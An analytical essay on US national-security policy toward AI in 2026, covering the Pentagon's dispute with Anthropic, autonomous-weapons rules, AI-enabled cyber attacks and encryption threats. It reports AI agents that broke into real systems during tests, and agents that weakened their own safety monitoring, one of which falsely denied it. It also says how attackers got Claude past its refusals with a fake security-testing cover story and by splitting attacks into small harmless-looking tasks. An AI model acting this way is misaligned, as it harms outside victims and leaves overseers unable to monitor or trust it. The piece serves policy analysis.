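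Anthropic was reportedly willing to change its terms but refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February 2026 (Amodei, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected to them for now because current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

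The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defense contractors from working with it. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Anthropic's products. As far as the public knows, the Pentagon was not running any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, so this part of the dispute was about what the Pentagon might want to do later.

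Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. A federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. In the majority's view, officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

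Both sides had a reasonable point about control. A company that can change a model after selling it can influence military operations in a way a rifle maker cannot, and the company is unelected. But the developer also knows better than most buyers where its model fails, and a contract for "all lawful purposes" does not make the model more reliable. The judges ruled on the government's powers over a supplier, not on whether Claude was fit to run a weapon.

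### The new presidential memorandum

In June, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order the national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of up to a year.

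The same memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the "ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. This definition is clearer than anything the threat assessment says about control. The memorandum also leaves commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. Trump justified faster adoption partly by claiming that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", a charge the intelligence agencies had not made in their public report.

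Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and told him to review it annually after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to warn that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk, and asked what he would do if the new version shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less concerned. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to put reliability first, since it has to use the weapons.

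Horowitz's argument is partly convincing, because soldiers have good reason to reject a weapon that might attack them. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had an uneven effect. The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Staffing is a clearer problem, because the office that helps teach the guidelines was allowed in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February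 2026.

Hegseth has meanwhile kept asking for speed. In January he was prepared to accept "imperfect alignment" in exchange for it, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes concerns cost, scale and adaptation, and does not mention human judgment.

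### The Senate's rules for military AI

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defense bill, which would put some of the Pentagon's policy into law. The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and explain the phrase in more detail, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and end its operation. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would keep a central file of failures and near misses.

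The requirement to intervene is hard to reconcile with the main reason for building these weapons, which is to keep working when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Without that link, the operator cannot supervise the weapon. It could still shut itself down after a set time or outside a set area, as the current directive already calls for, but those limits are fixed in advance and give the operator no control over the attack itself.

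The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and does not try to slow it down. The committee gave the job of checking the weapons to a testing office whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds. It proposed one absolute rule, that AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

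### AI systems that went beyond their instructions

After March, companies published evidence on the possibility Gabbard seems to have had in mind. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). These cases show that agents sometimes misbehave but not how often, because the count comes without the number of tasks that went normally and includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish.

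The case with the widest political effect was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay is as troubling as the breach, because a government that does not know about a breach cannot correct the system or warn the people whose records it holds.

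Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a test of its hacking ability. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

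In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged its models' behavior in these incidents misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents can look like ordinary human mistakes, since people asked the models to attack, told them the targets were not real and left the connection open. A security tester whose employer sends him to the wrong address has not decided to rob anyone, but a careful tester would notice that a family lives there, and Anthropic held its models to a similar standard. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

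OpenAI attributed two later cases to over-persistence, which means continuing with a task when a sensible person would stop and ask. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said on 20 October that this could be "benign", but also that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence does not easily explain why one of the agents falsely denied what it had done. The denial may have been a lie or just a mistake, since language models often describe their own actions wrongly.

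The remedy depends on the cause. Better isolation of tests would prevent a repeat of the configuration error, but a tendency to push past limits would persist in ordinary use, where the model works with customers' real systems. The monitoring cases are more worrying for the government because monitoring is half of what "controllable" means in the June memorandum. If an agent can weaken monitoring, the people in charge may not know when to step in.

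These incidents support the modest part of Gabbard's warning, that AI can act in ways nobody authorized and harm outsiders, though the known harm was small and they don't show that machines have ambitions of their own. They also lend some support to Amodei's doubts about reliability, though the evidence comes partly from his own company's failures. A model that mistakes a real network for a simulated one is poorly suited to choosing targets. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber operations, so it would not have applied even if the Pentagon had been running these agents.

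### The White House accord and three bills

The administration responded mainly with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI, not just for machines far beyond human ability. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

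On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor might well have caught the configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents, but it is harder to see how one would detect a model's tendency to keep going when it should stop, which the developers themselves have trouble explaining.

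Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
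- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with incidents like the Medicare breach, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give companies a financial reason to prevent such actions, whatever their cause. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. The approval before release that Schiff proposes would also come too late for some known cases, since Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during testing.

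The accord and the three bills do not appear to cite the Annual Threat Assessment. Trump's June memorandum does not mention it either, although he addressed it to the director of national intelligence, among others. The assessment would have given the drafters of these documents little to use, because the agencies described no case of AI escaping human control and proposed no specific safeguard.

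## AI in cyber attacks and defence

The AI agents in those incidents broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. Criminals and spies use the same abilities deliberately. In March, ODNI mentioned this danger in a single clause, and Gabbard's only example in her testimony was an extortion case from the summer of 2025. A more serious case, which Anthropic blamed on the Chinese state, had been public for four months by then.

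### The extortion case in Gabbard's testimony

According to the written statement that ODNI prepared for the Senate, unnamed "cyber actors" used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions in several countries. The statement doesn't name the tool or its maker, but the details match a case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which came out that month and lists the same four kinds of victim. The statement is almost certainly describing the same operation. August is probably the date of the report rather than the attacks, because Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June.

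The criminal gave Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods of attack and a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude Code then searched thousands of internet-facing systems for weak points, helped during live break-ins, collected passwords and wrote malicious software that was hard to detect. It also sorted the stolen data, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do.

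Most demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid. It is unclear how many organizations the criminal breached, since the full report describes an operation "potentially affecting" at least 17, while the company's shorter account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), describes 17 as targets. Gabbard's list left out a defense contractor from which the criminal took export-controlled documents, though that victim would have been the most relevant for an intelligence chief addressing Congress.

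Defense One called the operation "China-run" in its account of Gabbard's Senate testimony, but no other public source supports this. Her written Senate statement, the statement she delivered in the House and ExecutiveGov's account all refer only to "cyber actors". Anthropic described a single cybercriminal and named no country, as did The Japan Times (2025) when the case became public. The only clue to nationality, a request to communicate in Russian in Anthropic's reconstruction of the instruction file, points away from China. It is a weak clue because Anthropic wrote the sample as an illustration and people in many countries speak Russian.

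Defense One may have confused the case with another in the same Anthropic report, in which a Chinese hacker used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. It is even more likely to have confused it with the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November. Until someone publishes better evidence, the extortion case is best described as the work of one criminal of unknown nationality who wanted money.

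### The espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China

Anthropic detected the second operation in mid-September 2025 and made it public on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

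| | Extortion, reported August 2025 | Espionage, reported November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, according to Anthropic | One criminal, no country named | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Aim | Ransom | Intelligence |
| Scale | At least 17 organizations | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
| What people did | Wrote the instructions and directed the intrusions | Chose the targets and approved the main steps |
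| What the AI did | Helped at every stage, from search to ransom note | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work |

The group built software that ran many copies of Claude at once and passed results between them. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A person chose a target.
2. Claude examined the target's systems and reported possible weaknesses.
3. A person approved an attack, and Claude carried it out.
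4. Claude collected passwords and, with approval, used them to reach further systems.
5. Claude sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and a person decided what to keep.

Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got around this by claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defenses, and by splitting each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own.

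Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told two House subcommittees on 17 December 2025 what the attribution was based on. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he gives three grounds: technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide, targets that fitted China's known interests, and working hours that matched the Chinese working day, including breaks for lunch and national holidays.

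The third ground is the weakest. A schedule can show that people worked in China but not that they worked for the state, and a careful impostor could copy it. China also had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025, so the holiday pattern must come from activity outside the few weeks of the campaign. The first ground is probably the strongest, but Anthropic has not published the evidence. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Anthropic's conclusion, stated with "high confidence", is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

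### How much the AI did by itself

Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". The Republicans who asked the company to testify were more cautious, calling it "partially autonomous" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025).

Several specialists thought even that went too far, or at least doubted the figure of 80 to 90 percent. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the operation looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy" and that existing software could have saved as much effort. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details believable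 but thought the account as a whole was probably overstated. Others suspected a marketing motive, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, in which the security researcher Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else can.

Anthropic was inconsistent about what its percentage measures. It wrote of "tactical work" in one place and human "effort" in another, and Graham spoke of tasks. The company's two worked examples give times instead. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. If the low figures in each example are paired, and the high figures likewise, people supplied only about 3 to 5 percent of the time. But those minutes included the decisions to attack and to steal, so people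 could have had a great deal of control while spending little time. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions in each attack.

Anthropic has also been inconsistent about the extortion case. In August 2025 Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. By November, when it reported the more dramatic spying case, the company was saying that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion case. It also initially wrote that the spies' system made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

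Still, a marketing motive explains less of Anthropic's report than it seems to. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defense and used the report to recommend it, but it also admitted that spies had fooled Claude and published facts that make the attack look less impressive. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented passwords, so people had to check its results. Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Graham told Congress that security specialists already knew every technique the attackers used. The attackers' results were not very good, which partly answers Tentler.

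Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, gave the best reply to the skeptics. He agreed that the attacks were "trivial", but thought that critics who stopped there had missed that people were now assisting the AI, rather than the AI assisting them. Graham estimated that one operator with Claude could do the work of a team of ten. If the true figure is even half that, a spy agency can attack several times as many targets with its existing staff, whether or not the software counts as autonomous.

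### What the cyber section leaves out

The 2026 report does not mention the November campaign, although Congress had held a hearing on it three months earlier. AI also bears on two trends that the report's cyber section describes. The agencies write that ransomware groups are shifting to "faster, high-volume attacks". AI should make such attacks easier, but the agencies give no cause for the shift. They also warn about North Koreans who use false credentials to get remote technology jobs and send their pay home to fund weapons. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, so AI may let it place many more.

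Outside critics concentrated on older operations. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, the National Interest article from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Montgomery and Yang (2026) complain that the report understates cyber risks, although they give its cyber analysis a "strong grade". Kozlowskyj wanted the agencies to name two intrusion campaigns again, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, gained lasting access to American infrastructure and could use that access for sabotage in a crisis. Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies to spy.

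An article on longform.social points out that hidden access to water and power systems "does not expire" when the agencies stop describing it. But the article exaggerates when it describes the 2026 analysis as almost entirely about cyber attacks linked to open war, because the agencies still write that China and Russia continue their "pre-positioning efforts", meaning they gain access now to use later.

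Emilio Iasiello, a former cyber intelligence analyst, defended the agencies in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. He argues that an unclassified report should rank cyber threats against other threats, that infrastructure companies already get the details in private briefings, and that anyone else can read indictments and government advisories. His first point is fair, but the other two better justify leaving out new information than leaving out two names that everyone in the field knows. Naming them again would have revealed no secret, and it would have let members of Congress see whether a threat from the previous year's report had grown or shrunk.

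The critics give the agencies too much credit on AI. The technology chapter has only one clause on cyber operations and never mentions critical infrastructure, yet Montgomery and Yang praise the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers for adversary operations" and connecting both to the defense of critical infrastructure. Kozlowskyj writes much the same.

### Attacks and repairs since March

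Gabbard forecast that AI would make both attackers and defenders faster. The clearest test came in October 2026 and involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Security researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

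Finding a flaw before attackers do protects no one until website owners install the fix. Attackers can also study the fix to identify the flaw, and AI can help them do so quickly. In this case, word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

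The defenders succeeded in that case, though with some drawbacks. They had advantages they will not always have. The researchers who found the flaws chose to report them, and PHP has developers who could respond at once. A forgotten program inside a hospital's equipment may have no one to repair it. Five days without mass attacks is also a short time, because some owners take months to update their sites.

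AI has helped attackers too. Researchers at OALABS documented a fairly unskilled hacker who used Claude and an OpenAI coding tool to survey targets, analyze stolen data and write code, according to Teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking*. The malware catalogue Malpedia tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 separate groups or operations, and the company's November 2025 report with one. The increase does not measure how fast attacks are growing, because the later report covers many cases, some of which may not involve hacking, and Anthropic has become better at finding misuse.

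The largest theft of the year shows that attackers can also use a victim's own AI tools. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). In her written statement, Gabbard said North Korea "probably" stole $2 billion in all of 2025, about a third as much. The thieves hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps, such as sham job interviews, needed no AI. If he is right, companies that give AI tools access to their systems also give intruders something new to take over.

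These cases support Gabbard's forecast of faster attack and defense, but they don't show which side gained more. Public cases are a poor sample because quiet repairs go unreported and successful spies stay hidden. A better measure would compare how long attackers take to exploit a newly published flaw with how long system owners take to repair it. If AI shortens the time to exploit flaws more than the time to repair them, attackers are gaining, even if defenders find most of the flaws.

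Anthropic and its critics agree that AI has made cyber attacks cheaper. Defenders still have some lasting advantages, because they can examine their own code and AI companies can give them new models before public release. But the head start from early access is short, because Chinese open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking ability by only about six or seven months, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

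### Why quantum computers threaten encryption

ODNI discusses encryption only in its passage on quantum computing. HSToday's *U.S. Intelligence Puts Quantum on Par with AI, Expands Threat Definition* welcomed that passage as official support for people who had long warned about the danger.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. RSA, one of the best-known systems, uses the product of two prime numbers. Any computer can multiply the primes instantly, but if the primes are large enough, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Anyone who recovered them could read the messages they protect.

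A quantum computer could use a shortcut to find a number's prime factors, which is easiest to see with 15. When the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) are divided by 15, the remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle is four steps long. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the prime factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and sometimes a second try with a starting number other than 2. The hard part is finding the cycle's length, because for a 600-digit number the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the length efficiently.

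Quantum computers use qubits in place of ordinary bits. ODNI's statement that qubits can "encode exponentially more information than bits" is misleading. A complete description of many qubits takes an enormous quantity of numbers, but reading them yields only one ordinary bit per qubit. The hard part is arranging the calculation so that those few bits reveal the length of the cycle.

The agencies acknowledge that no country has built a quantum computer large enough to break widely used encryption, and they give no date for one. The danger starts earlier because a spy agency can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has such a computer. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the December 2025 hearing, said America's adversaries were already storing messages for this purpose, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum encryption,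 which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

### The weaknesses that AI found

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they had told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards.

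Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the NSA had called for the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The findings do not break RSA-2048, the version of RSA common in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026).

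AI had already helped weaken older encryption that autumn. The public record for splitting an RSA number into its primes had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September two programmers used AI agents to adapt existing software to run on graphics chips, and raised the record to 862 and then 896 bits, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). In November Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, which some old systems still use.

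The September records came from better engineering, which will not be enough on its own to break modern keys. By the standard formula for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which an organization with a large data center could manage. Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit one. A new mathematical weakness is more serious because it can make that formula obsolete for the algorithm it affects, and no one can predict how much less work an attack would then take.

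The agencies finished their report almost nine months before the discovery, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing it. However, they tied the danger to a quantum computer, which affects how much warning a government can expect. Building a large quantum computer takes years, rare equipment and many specialists, all of which spies can watch. A mathematical discovery can come with less warning, because anyone with a strong model and enough computing power could make one and keep it secret. The 2026 report covers AI and quantum computing in the same chapter, but the agencies did not consider that AI might threaten encryption before quantum computers were ready.

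Switching to post-quantum encryption protects against both dangers, but there is now less time to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. If Chinese laboratories trail American ones in mathematics by four to eight months, the gap between the two countries' public models, they could find the same weaknesses between April and August 2027. They may need longer, because the American models that found the weaknesses are unreleased and presumably ahead of the public ones. But knowing that the weaknesses exist could also speed up their search. Few large organizations can replace their encryption that fast, and replacing it will not protect messages that someone has already copied.
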